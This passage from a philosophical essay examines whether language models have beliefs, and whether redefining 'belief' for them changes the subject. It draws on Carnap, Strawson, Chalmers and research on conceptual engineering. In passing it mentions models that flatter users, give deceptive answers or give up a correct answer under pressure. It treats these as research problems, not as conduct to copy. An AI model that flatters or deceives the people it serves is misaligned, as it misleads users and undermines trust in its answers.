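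A good excuse of this kind makes predictions. If tokens explain the mistake about "strawberry", the model should do better when a user separates the letters. Where failures follow no identifiable pattern, the critic's explanation remains better.

The other debunking argument uses a model's causal history to explain its behaviour without mentioning mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues find that this argument weakens the case for a rich mental life but doesn't rule out every mental state. A correct account of how a model came to write something need not rule out belief, just as an account of someone's schooling doesn't show that they have no beliefs about geography.

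Researchers also use mental words for models, as when they ask what a model knows. Grzankowski and colleagues read such statements literally unless someone offers a more plausible reading. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor argues more generally that psychological words keep their literal meaning when science extends them to new systems. But researchers who speak literally may still be using a word in a technical sense. For example, a team that defines knowledge as ranking correct answers above wrong ones can say literally that a model knows something without meaning what the traveller meant about Ulaanbaatar.

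Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest position. Everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute a mental state to a model if we can understand that state in undemanding terms, though other evidence can override that reason. They think knowledge, belief and desire can qualify, but urge more caution about conscious experience.

### Does interpretivism find beliefs everywhere?

Interpretivism most easily supports the view that models already have beliefs, because it requires only that beliefs explain their behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald note that even a made-up answer can meet this requirement. If a model says without evidence that a professor called Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to say that Lu's office is in Cambridge.

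The usual complaint about interpretivism is that it makes beliefs too common. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that it would imply that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat. In DeVita's view, such descriptions can make sense of behaviour without being true, and they suggest that machines have the psychology of living things.

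Interpretivists can exclude thermostats and ELIZA because simpler descriptions predict their behaviour at least as well. Deep Blue is harder to exclude, since we can predict many of its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its king. DeVita suggests that it may be processing data instead of pondering moves. But it could be doing both, just as a human player's neurons fire while she thinks about her next move.

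DeVita proposes to describe models in neutral terms. In a "B-state", for example, a query draws on a system's stored information and produces an output with a certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids the word "belief", but a certainty attached to an answer closely resembles a degree of belief, so the proposal may change the word more than it changes how models are described.

It is harder to accept that a robot vacuum has beliefs than that it has *quasi*-beliefs, because "quasi-belief" is a new word with no ordinary use. Lederman and Mahowald have no objection to very simple believers, and note that many theories already attribute beliefs to spiders and fish. Goldstein and Levinstein add that language models meet the conditions for representation to a higher degree than a Roomba does. But anyone who says that the ordinary word already applies has to respect its ordinary use, and many competent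 speakers would deny that a vacuum cleaner believes anything. An interpretivist who tells these speakers to change how they speak is no longer reporting what "belief" means.

This charge applies less to Cappelen and Dever because they don't rely on interpretivism. Their argument starts from the observation that language models answer questions, which a robot vacuum doesn't do.

### If belief requires experience

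Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their book, and Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretivists don't require it for belief. Ordinary usage gives some support for separating belief from consciousness. Cappelen and Dever cite a 2023 survey in which only 10.5% of US adults thought ChatGPT was sentient, yet people routinely say that it knows and understands things. But the survey had no question about belief, and Schwitzgebel thinks that in present English a system without experience is at most a borderline believer.

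Someone who is unsure which of them is right should be less confident that models have beliefs. Let *B* be the claim that a model has beliefs, *E* the claim that it has experiences, and *R* the claim that belief requires experience. If *B* and *R* are both true, so is *E*. It follows that

*P*(*B*) ≤ *P*(*E*) + 1 − *P*(*R*).

A person who gives *E* a probability of 0.1 and *R* a probability of 0.5 can therefore give *B* at most 0.6, however well the model answers questions.

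If *R* were true, Cappelen and Dever could turn the objection around again and conclude that models have experiences. They are willing to reason this way about pleasure, saying that if desire really requires it, we can infer that models feel it. But a correct answer about the capital of France would then be evidence of conscious experience, and the case for experience would be no stronger than the case for belief it came from. The rule they apply to Smith and the gun would also require them to weigh that case against the evidence that models have no experiences, which they haven't examined. Grzankowski and colleagues would have to move belief to the list of states that call for caution. Interpretivists would have the wrong theory of belief, though their predictions about what models write would be as good as before. Anyone who wanted to call the states those predictions rely on "beliefs"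 without showing that models have experiences would need a new definition.

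## The objection that a new definition changes the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson attacked Carnap's method of explication. Pinder (2018) recounts his analogy in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. Giving exact scientific definitions to someone puzzled by an everyday concept, Strawson argued, is like giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. The textbook may be accurate, but the man was asking about people's feelings. Strawson concluded that such definitions "change the subject" instead of solving philosophical problems.

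Pinder finds a detailed argument behind this remark. The kind of problem Strawson had in mind begins with an argument that seems sound but has a conclusion we can't accept. Suppose a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say that only one person is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. To solve the problem, we would have to find the faulty step and explain why it looked right. A physicist could suggest that we talk about temperature instead, as measured by thermometers. The argument then fails, because a thermometer will show that at least one person has misjudged the plate's temperature. But we still don't know what was wrong with the argument about warmth.

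A similar problem arises for belief. An assistant built on a language model correctly names the capital of France however a user words the question, and corrects people who say it is Lyon. Anything that does this seems to believe that Paris is the capital. But the assistant is a program that computes probabilities for the next token, and such a program seems unable to believe anything. A researcher might define belief as having accurate, coherent internal states that guide what a model writes. The program can have beliefs under this definition, so the puzzle disappears. But someone who found both arguments convincing still doesn't know which was wrong in the sense of belief they had in mind, or why it appealed to them. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, similarly points out that a technical report on a companion app's architecture and training won't necessarily satisfy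 a user who asks whether their AI companion understands them.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a precision cutting instrument, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. But as the philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out, the bacteriologist's problem was never about pocketknives. Similarly, an engineer who wants to correct a model's mistake about France can redefine "belief" without changing the subject, because her problem is not about the everyday concept. The astronomers who redefined "planet" after discovering Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, were not changing the subject either, because they wanted a principled way to classify objects in space. But someone who asks whether a chatbot believes what it tells her is asking about belief in the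 everyday sense, so a new definition would change the subject.

Strawson also assumes that the new concept replaces the old one. Researchers who keep both can try to reason from one to the other. Maher suggests that if a precise concept agrees with the everyday one in cases we are sure about, a result about the precise concept is some evidence about the everyday one. A definition of belief that correctly classified people, dogs and stones would therefore give us some reason to accept how it classifies language models. But the reason seems weak, because all the clear examples of believers are animals. They have bodies, needs and experiences as well as internal states that guide their behaviour, so agreement on these cases can't show which of these features the everyday concept requires.

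### Three complaints about one word

Critics who say that a new definition changes the subject may mean that sentences using the word now have a different meaning, that hearers will keep drawing the inferences the old meaning supported, or that the word makes a research result seem more significant than it is. A definition can be open to one of these complaints without the others. For example, in physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. "Work" clearly has a different meaning here than in everyday speech, but nobody concludes that holding the suitcase isn't tiring.

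A difference in meaning causes trouble when an argument switches between the two senses:

- The model believes that the bridge is safe.
- Anyone who says what they believe is being sincere.
- So the model is being sincere when it says that the bridge is safe.

If an argument's first premise uses a stipulated sense of "believes" and its second uses the ordinary sense, the conclusion doesn't follow. Writers can mark the stipulated sense, as Schwitzgebel does with his asterisk, to show that the two differ, but the argument still needs an extra premise connecting them. An argument that moves from quasi-belief to belief needs one too.

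### What hearers infer

Hearers may ignore the mark. When we hear that Maria believes the bridge is safe, we usually assume that she would be sincere in saying so, that her opinion deserves some trust, that she has a mind and that it matters how we treat her. A definition based on accurate states that guide output supports only limited trust, on subjects where researchers have tested the accuracy. Sincerity may require much more. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes Bernard Williams's view that only someone who could choose to assert insincerely can assert sincerely.

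Under Shanahan's rough test for mental language, it is harmless to say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. Language models are harder to place, because telling one to "think step by step" can improve its answers. A user who sees this work may go on to draw other inferences from mental language that have no such support. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed publicly that the company's LaMDA model was conscious and, as Shevlin recounts, sought legal representation for it. In the transcripts Lemoine released, the model writes about its own thoughts and feelings, so more careful definitions in research papers would probably have made no difference. But the case shows that technical knowledge doesn't always protect people from these inferences.

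Surveys differ on how many people attribute consciousness to chatbots. Shevlin reports a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a probability above zero of having conscious experiences. That includes anyone who put the chance at 1%, so it shows openness more than conviction. In a 2025 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. They seemed to be responding mainly to adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question.

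These surveys asked about consciousness, but people can also disagree about whether an ascribed thought is real. We say that Donald Duck thinks the chipmunks want his pancakes without supposing that he has any thoughts. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study to find out whether people treat robots' thoughts the same way. They asked 66 people to choose the statement closest to their own view.

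| View of robots' "thoughts and intentions" | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have them, or can have them | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| I don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| Robots lack genuine ones, or cannot have them | 71.2% | 51.5% |

The participants then rated claims about thinking, such as that it requires a nervous system. When they reconsidered robots in principle, 60 of the 66 gave the same answer as before. This was a small convenience sample of Swedish speakers, with a median age of 27, and the questions were about robots, not chatbots. If the result holds more widely, most people who hear that a robot "thinks" something won't conclude that it has real thoughts, so the complaint about old inferences is less worrying. But more than a quarter of the participants didn't rule out real thoughts in today's robots.

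None of these studies tested the effect of a redefined word. Researchers could do so by giving several groups the same description of a model, changing only the verb ("believes", "quasi-believes" or "carries the information"). They could ask each group whether the model is sincere and whether it would be wrong to delete it. If the answers hardly differed, critics would have little reason to blame the word.

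### Wishful mnemonics

Researchers can also mislead themselves through the names they choose. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott advised calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements part of understanding.

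Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same problem in the names of tests. After programs outscored people on tests with names like "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset", a headline announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a narrow part of reading, and programs could do well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Models have improved a lot since then, but we still can't judge from a test's name how much of an ability it measures.

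McDermott's advice applies to the study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which counted a concept active inside a model as a "belief". If they had reported that a false suggestion in the prompt reduces a model's "G0034" for the true answer, the measurements would be the same, but nobody would conclude that the model had changed its mind. But "G0034" doesn't suggest what to test next, whereas a researcher who suspects that a state is a belief has a reason to check how it handles negation and whether it affects advice about umbrellas. The word "belief" does harm when researchers treat it as a substitute for those tests.

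Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common human-like descriptions have become. Their method hides the name of a system in a sentence and uses an older language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

*A* = log [(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it)].

If "he" and "she" have a combined probability of 0.06 and "it" has 0.03, *A* is log 2, which is above zero, so the sentence counts as human-like. Among computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model, the share with at least one such sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Longer abstracts could explain part of the rise, because an abstract with more sentences has more chances to qualify. The figures also don't show whether the language misled anyone.

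Ibrahim and Cheng mainly worry that assuming models are like people limits which solutions researchers try. If researchers think of a model that flatters its users as a person who lacks confidence, they may write prompts about self-assertion when they should be examining how training produced the flattery. If they attribute a deceptive answer to an intention, they may look for a deceptive trait in the model and overlook what was special about that context. Calling a state a "belief" could have a similar effect. People's beliefs usually survive a change of wording, so a researcher might test one wording and assume the result holds for others.

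Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to eliminate human-like language, which they credit with helping to inspire useful methods such as step-by-step prompting. Avoiding human comparisons can also lead to mistakes. Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describes "mechanistic chauvinism", the tendency to deny that a model's way of doing something shows genuine competence because people do it differently.

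### Bare models and the systems around them

Shanahan's reasons for withholding the word "believes" apply most clearly to what he calls the bare-bones model, the next-token predictor on its own. This model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Some of the sequences it predicts state facts, but in Shanahan's view only people, such as those who ask the questions or wrote the training text, can see how those sequences relate to truth.

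A chatbot adds to the language model a program that takes turns with a user, so it at least has behaviour to explain. Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether this whole system has beliefs, though he originally answered that a simple one doesn't. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he was making a claim about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not proposing a theory of what belief is. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations where someone finds something out and then changes what they say and do. If you ask a friend whether a pot is full of water, she can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't.

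Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as a system gains the ability to take in images, then to retrieve web pages and run code, and finally to control a robot or an avatar. By this standard, "believes" suits many current systems better than the ones he first wrote about. A coding agent that runs a test, finds that it fails and rewrites the program has found something out and acted on it, though only inside a computer. Shanahan also accepts mental words as shorthand for precisely defined mechanisms if nobody reads more into them, but he thinks models have become too convincing for researchers to count on that.

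The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made a related complaint about brains in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). Neuroscientists often write that the brain, or a part of it, believes or decides something. Bennett and Hacker called this the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only for the whole. In their view, a woman can believe it will rain, but it makes no sense to say her cortex does. A scientist may give "believes" a new sense that applies to a cortex, but then has to explain that sense and can't rely on the inferences the ordinary word supports.

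This complaint counts against saying that one layer of a network "knows" the capital of France. It is weaker against definitions that attribute a belief to a whole instance because of its internal states, since a person may also believe something because of the state of her brain. But critics can reply that the bare model is only part of a chatbot. Dennett rejected the complaint altogether. He argued that parts of a person can have simpler versions of mental states, and that describing them this way helps scientists explain how the whole person works.

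### Role play and make-believe

Some critics want to keep using mental language for convenience without ascribing mental states to models. In 2023 Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say that the character believes Paris is the capital of France, and predict its answers as we would for a character in a play. This makes sense of some very strange outputs. Shevlin describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a model run a vending machine business, and the model wrote that it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Although the model had no body, what it wrote would suit a shopkeeper in a story.

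Shevlin objects that this attitude is hard to keep up, because companion apps use emotional language and other techniques designed to make users forget the fiction. He also asks who is playing the role. A character in a play sounds angry because a real actor intends the character to. If nothing behind a chatbot has beliefs or intentions, we need another explanation for why we can predict its character so well.

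One possible explanation is that the model mindlessly combines patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result usually makes some sense, though no single player is its author. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted between voices, but not current assistants, which keep a stable character while they search the web and respond to what they find. He suggests that these assistants may have minimal beliefs and desires of their own.

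Shevlin is right that something must keep the character consistent and update it when, for example, a web page gives a new price. But states that carry information could do both, whether or not they count as beliefs, so critics who prefer to talk about role play still need an account of these states.

Mallory applies the idea of fiction to chatbot text. On many theories of meaning, this text is literally meaningless because no speaker intended anything by it. Mallory argues that it is still meaningful in a game of make-believe, just as a doll is a baby in a child's game. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, reported that his secretary had watched him work on it for months, but asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. Weizenbaum saw this as delusion. On Mallory's account, she could have imagined that ELIZA was an intelligent listener while knowing that it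 wasn't.

People can learn facts from make-believe. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Similarly, someone can treat a voice assistant's answer, "Ouagadougou", as part of a make-believe conversation and learn the capital of Burkina Faso. But many users would deny that they are pretending, and as Cappelen and Dever observed, they tend to stand by such talk when challenged. Mallory treats the meaning of a chatbot's text as a separate question from whether its internal states represent anything. The boot helps us find Crotone because Italy is shaped roughly like one. A chatbot can help us with capitals only if something inside it, or in a source it consults, tracks which city is the capital of which country.

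### Finding another word

Another option is to use new technical terms. Shanahan praises researchers who edited a model's stored facts for calling those facts "factual associations". He thinks we may need to live with these systems for a long time before we learn how best to talk about them.

Critics may object to the new terms too. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, Jessica imagines a speaker who meets objections for mentioning language models' beliefs. The speaker tries "subjective distributions", but someone says that "subjective" implies experience. "Belief-like representation", "pseudo-probability vectors" and plain "states" also draw objections. In the comments, Jessica explains that the speaker who inspired the dialogue had a real problem. Decision theorists conventionally call such probabilities beliefs, and she has never seen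 anyone object to this usage for idealised rational agents.

One reader replied that "belief" invites people to think of a model as a person, while the problems with the other words are mostly technical. This is a good reason to avoid the word in headlines, where there is no room for a definition. For papers, another reader suggested a note saying that the terms come from methods for studying people and that models don't have beliefs in the same sense. But measuring only a stipulated state can't support the claim that models lack beliefs in the ordinary sense. It would be more accurate to define the term and say that the study takes no position on whether models have beliefs as people do.

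## What keeps a redefined word on the same subject

Someone planning a trip with a travel assistant built on a language model may wonder whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France. They may want to know whether the assistant will use this fact when planning a route, for example by looking for a hotel in Paris if they ask for a night in the French capital between Lille and Lyon. They may also want to know whether the assistant takes anything to be true, as they do themselves. A new definition of "belief" could help answer the first question and be useless for the second.

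Critics who repeat Strawson's charge don't always say which question they have in mind. The philosopher Herman Cappelen stated the charge in general form in *Fixing Language* (2018), as the worry that the new definition gives us only "the illusion of an answer" (quoted in McPherson and Plunkett 2024), because the answer concerns something we weren't asking about. To judge whether that has happened, we need an account of what keeps a word on the same subject when its definition changes.

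### Carnap's four criteria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four criteria that Carnap thought a good explication should meet, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take over the uses that matter. It should be exact, and it should also be fruitful, which means that it helps people state general laws and connect one finding with another. Among concepts that do equally well on these three criteria, the simplest is best.

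Two concepts can be similar without covering exactly the same things. People used to count whales as fish, and zoologists replaced that everyday concept with one that excludes whales. The new concept is more fruitful because we can infer that an animal has gills from its being a fish in the zoological sense, which we couldn't do if whales counted as fish. But a harbour official whose rules charged a fee for every fish landed, whales included, would still need the old concept.

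Carnap wanted people to decide which uses of the old concept to preserve before they looked for a new one. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, explicated "true" as it applies to sentences and ignored "true friend". A researcher might likewise choose to preserve the use of "believes" to predict what something will do. A definition in terms of accurate internal states that guide output then does well on similarity. It does much worse if the use to preserve is saying that someone takes something to be true, with all that this involves for a person. The definition is more exact than the everyday concept, though less simple than the one-line definition of quasi-belief. Its fruitfulness cannot be stipulated, because it depends on experimental results.

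Carnap also had a further answer to Strawson. He thought that many philosophical problems arise from imprecise language, and that a more exact language can reveal the mistake. His work on confirmation is a good example. Let *P*(*H*) be the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence comes in, and *P*(*H*|*E*) its probability given the evidence. A scientist who says that the evidence confirms the hypothesis may mean that

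*P*(*H*|*E*) > 0.9 (or some other threshold),

or that

*P*(*H*|*E*) > *P*(*H*).

Evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.2 and still leave it unlikely, or lower it from 0.97 to 0.95 and still leave it very likely. Only the first kind of evidence supports the hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these assumptions were about high probability and others about increases in probability, which is the kind of diagnosis Strawson asked for.

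The puzzle about the assistant may have a similar solution. Its reliable answers make it seem to have beliefs, while the way it works makes it seem incapable of them. Schwitzgebel suspects that the everyday concept of belief contains conflicting strands. If the argument from its answers relies on a strand about behaviour and the argument from how it works relies on a strand about inner life, both conclusions may be true. But someone who asks whether the assistant takes anything to be true in the way they do has already chosen a strand, so Carnap's reply doesn't help them.

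### The function of the word

Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, treats the content of a concept as a way of dividing up possibilities. The concept of a dog separates all actual and possible dogs from everything else. If this division were essential to the concept, any change in it would produce a different concept, so people could replace concepts but never improve them. Haslanger argues that some concepts can survive such a change if they keep their function. One of her examples, which Belleri (2021) discusses in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, is "family". The word now covers more kinds of household than it did in 1952, but people still use it to keep track of how domestic life works, including who brings up children and who inherits property. Michael Prinzing and Amie Thomasson also appeal to function. Prinzing identifies a concept's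 function with the uses it was designed for, whether or not anyone intended the design.

To apply this reply to belief, we have to know what people use belief ascriptions for. In Curry's *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Ascribing this belief helps her predict which bets they will place and understand why they turn down an invitation to watch Sunday's match, since they expect more chances to watch Poland in the summer. Curry adds that we also use such ascriptions to evaluate people and try to influence them. When we say that the assistant believes Paris is the capital, we can predict where it will look for a hotel and explain why it looked there. The question about the route therefore stays the same if a redefinition of "belief" preserves these uses.

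Belleri objects that we can describe the same function broadly or narrowly. Broadly described, "family" has always tracked domestic life. Narrowly described, it tracked domestic life in 1952 within a system built around marriage between men and women, and it no longer does. Neither description is wrong, so a critic can always choose the one on which the function has changed. The function of "belief" might likewise be to help us anticipate what something will do, given how it represents the world, or to help us understand what other people do, think and feel. A definition that leaves out experience keeps the first function but only part of the second.

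If everyone accepted the broad description, "belief" would keep its main function, and Haslanger's reply would succeed for the word. But someone who had used the word to ask whether the assistant takes anything to be true would have lost that use of it and would be no closer to an answer.

### Saying the same thing

Cappelen answers the changing-the-subject objection by arguing that a word's topic is less specific than its exact meaning. Suppose one person says that Serena is strong, meaning strong for a tennis player, and another says it meaning strong for a celebrity. We can report that they both said Serena is strong. He takes such reports as a sign that two speakers share a topic, even when their words cover different things.

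Suppose a researcher says in a stipulated sense that the assistant believes Paris is the capital, and a user says so in the ordinary sense. A travel agent can report that they both said the assistant believes this without misleading anyone about where to go. But the same report would mislead people debating whether it would be wrong to delete the assistant, because the researcher didn't claim that it has a mind. By Cappelen's standard, the researcher and the user are therefore on the same subject when the question is where to travel, but not when it is whether the assistant takes things to be true.

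Belleri shows how agreement on one case can hide a difference in meaning. A journalist might read in both United Nations and US Justice Department documents that a prisoner was tortured. The UN definition covers severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or get information, while the US definition requires pain on the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. The prisoner suffered organ failure, so the documents agree. If his injuries had been less serious, the documents would have contradicted each other. The difference between the stipulated and ordinary senses of "belief" can go unnoticed in the same way when we talk about humans, because both senses apply to them. We get different answers from the two senses only when we ask whether something like the assistant has beliefs.

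Cappelen accepts that context affects whether two people count as having said the same thing. Belleri thinks this makes his reply too unstable, because a critic can always find a context in which the two people don't count as having said the same thing. This is a serious problem for a general theory of subjects, but it need not affect the travel agent example, where the context is clear.

### Whatever kind the word refers to

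Philosophers who study how people revise concepts often use belief as an example. Sawyer, in *Truth and Objectivity in Conceptual Engineering*, mentions a proposal by Andy Clark and Chalmers to extend the traditional understanding of belief. On Sawyer's view, which Belleri summarises in *'You're changing the subject'*, the content of a concept depends on a property or kind in the world, whatever people think about it. "Water" referred to the same substance before and after chemists discovered that it was H₂O. The discovery changed people's conception of water, which is the set of beliefs they associated with it. If "fish" had always referred to the zoologists' kind, people who called whales fish were wrong, and the zoologists corrected them without changing the subject.

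This reply keeps "belief" on the same subject, but it also means that a definition can't settle whether the assistant has beliefs. If the word already refers to a kind that includes the assistant's states, then the assistant has beliefs and nobody needs to redefine the word. If the kind requires conscious experience, a researcher who defines belief without experience has made a mistake about belief. Either way, we would have to investigate what the word refers to, which depends partly on what makes a category a kind. A traveller can ask the assistant for a few routes and see what it does without waiting for the result of that investigation.

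Belleri argues that what people are talking about can also depend on how they think about a kind. This seems right for the question about taking things to be true. The person who asks it is thinking of a particular feature of their own case. Even if philosophers established that "belief" refers to a kind that includes some of the assistant's states, that person could still ask whether those states have this feature.

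### When changing the subject does no harm

Some philosophers think continuity matters less than what a concept is for. Jennifer Nado relates concepts to people's aims and doesn't assume that each concept has one central function. This suggests asking directly whether a new concept serves the purpose at hand. Belleri defends a related view by distinguishing two kinds of inquiry. In a semantically conservative inquiry, words must keep their meanings. For example, a child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants to know about fish as people currently understand the word. In a semantically progressive inquiry, people are willing to change a word's meaning if it helps, as astronomers were when they asked what a planet is. Belleri accepts that the subject may then change, but thinks the inquiry can remain a single one because people still aim to answer the question they started with.

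But if we redefine "fish" while asking whether whales are fish, we may lose track of our question. Belleri suggests then replacing it with a more precise one, such as whether whales breathe through gills. Another of her examples is harder to accept. Erika asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, first taking free will to be the capacity to do otherwise and later redefining it as being the sole source of one's actions. Belleri says we might argue that Erika's question still stands because the notions of compatibility and determinism haven't changed. By that reasoning, "Does the assistant believe anything?" would still stand however we redefined "believe", so long as we didn't redefine "assistant" or "anything".

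The whale example is a better guide. Someone planning a trip can drop the word "believe" and ask which city the assistant will choose, just as a biologist can ask about gills. But someone who asks whether the assistant takes anything to be true the way they do is comparing it with themselves, and a new concept that omits this comparison no longer addresses their question. Mamin (2025), in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, likewise holds that some attempts to improve a concept need an especially strong kind of continuity.

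In her later paper, Belleri argues that the replies based on topic, function and reference all fail because each uses a loose standard for what counts as the same subject, and the critic can always insist on a strict one. Both standards are legitimate, so the dispute can't be settled until someone says which one the objection uses. We can choose between them by asking which of the two questions about the assistant we want to answer. A loose connection with ordinary belief is enough to predict a route, but finding out whether the assistant is like us in taking things to be true requires a strict one.

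### A new word or the old one

Another possible reply to Strawson is to admit changing the subject and say that the new subject is interesting too. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, distinguishes heteronymous engineering, which introduces a concept under a new word, from homonymous engineering, which gives an old word a new meaning. Someone who introduces a new word can often make this reply. "Quasi-belief" is a new word in this sense, though its second half links it to the old one.

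Chalmers and Clark had to choose between the two methods in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They described a man, Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook, and argued that he has beliefs in virtue of what the notebook contains. They could have called these "e-beliefs" and argued that e-belief plays the most important roles we associate with belief. They kept the word "belief" because they thought it already covered Otto's case and that using it would encourage people to let e-belief play those roles.

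Chalmers says that in theory we can use the old word to express anything we can express with the new one, but in practice the choice matters. It's difficult to get people to adopt a new word, and an old word already has an established place in their lives. Reformers who wanted equality for same-sex couples had good reason to prefer "marriage" to "civil union", because "marriage" had social and legal roles that "civil union" lacked.

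But those reformers wanted the roles to transfer. Someone who redefines "belief" to predict a model's output usually has no argument for transferring its other roles, such as our assumption that believers can be sincere or that it matters how we treat them, so the power of the old word is a reason to avoid it. Cappelen and Dever are in a different position, because they argue that models have goals and intentions as well as beliefs. Chalmers also sees no need in most cases to drop the old concept, since a concept that is useless for one purpose may be good for another. Researchers can use quasi-beliefs to predict routes and keep "belief" for questions about minds.

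### Barring the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes a method for finding out whether people disagree about the world or only about a word. He begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense that he passes its front, sides and back, because he is always facing its belly. Once people have distinguished these two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about. In another of Chalmers's examples, Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, declares that the whale is a fish while accepting that it has lungs and warm blood, so he and a zoologist may disagree only about the word "fish".

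The method is to bar the disputed word and see whether people can still state a disagreement. For a question of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with two terms that carry subscripts, each defined as one side would like. For belief, these might be:

- belief₁: an accurate, coherent internal state that guides what a system writes;
- belief₂: a state in which a system consciously takes something to be true.

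Suppose two people disagree about whether the assistant believes that Paris is the capital. If both think it has belief₁ and lacks belief₂, they were probably arguing about a word. If only one of them thinks it has belief₂, they have a real disagreement about whether the assistant is conscious. If they agree on both points but disagree about whether belief₁ is enough for sincerity, that could also be a real disagreement, or they might need to restate it without the word "sincerity" to find out. Chalmers expects disputes over which state is *really* belief to be at least partly verbal, but allows that people can really disagree about which systems have each state.

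The questions about the route and about taking things to be true are both easy to ask without "belief". But "takes to be true" may be ambiguous in the same way, so the disputants might have to bar it too. They could then ask whether it ever consciously seems to the assistant that something is so. If they also barred "consciously" and "seems", they might have no words left for their question. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and warns against concluding from it that there was no real dispute. People whose only moral word was "good" could still have a moral disagreement after barring that word, even though they might be unable to state it.

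### The case for a general term

Schwitzgebel argues for using one word for many kinds of believer. He imagines that some members of our society have an unusual internal architecture but act, reason and feel just as we do, and that we say they have "schmeliefs" instead of beliefs. Trina *believes* that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan *schmelieves* it. Anyone choosing a birthday present for either of them will care about what the two have in common, so we would need a third verb, which Schwitzgebel calls "lululieve", to cover both. This verb would be the most useful of the three for everyday purposes, and we would use it for new acquaintances, since we wouldn't know their architecture. Schwitzgebel concludes that the general term is what we meant by "believe" all along, or what we should have meant.

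The argument gives some evidence about what we meant by "belief", which is a fact about English, because we ascribe beliefs to strangers without knowing how their brains work. What we should have meant is a separate question that depends on our purposes, and a narrower term might suit an engineer who has to correct the assistant's mistakes.

Jordan also has the same kinds of experience as Trina, so the argument shows only that we don't need a separate word for a difference in architecture. We might still need one for a difference in experience. In a parallel argument about the assistant, Maria believes Paris is the capital while the assistant only believes\* it. A traveller who gets directions from both can use a word for what they share, and "believes\*" works because Maria meets its conditions too. This general term is the one we need for planning routes, but it leaves out the experiences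 that Maria has and the assistant may lack. Applying it to the assistant therefore doesn't establish whether the assistant takes things to be true as Maria does.

### When a stipulation is legitimate

Pinder, in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, argues that revising a concept is largely a matter of speaker-meaning, which is what a person means by a word rather than what the word means in the language. This makes revision much easier, because a researcher can use "belief" in a new sense without persuading every speaker of English to follow. But the researcher has to tell readers about the new sense.

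The researcher should also list the inferences that the new sense supports. Here is such a list for the five-clause definition based on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

| If the assistant "believes" that Paris is the capital, can we infer that | Answer |
|---|---|
| it will send a traveller who wants the French capital to Paris? | Usually, if route planning is among the tasks researchers used to test clause 4. |
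| it will also treat "France's capital is Paris" as true? | Usually. Clause 2 requires agreement between paraphrases. |
| Paris really is the capital? | Not with certainty. Clause 1 allows some mistakes, even on subjects that the training covered well. |
| it will keep to this answer if a user insists on Lyon? | No. None of the clauses is about resisting pressure. |
| it is sincere when it says so? | No. None of the clauses is about honesty. |
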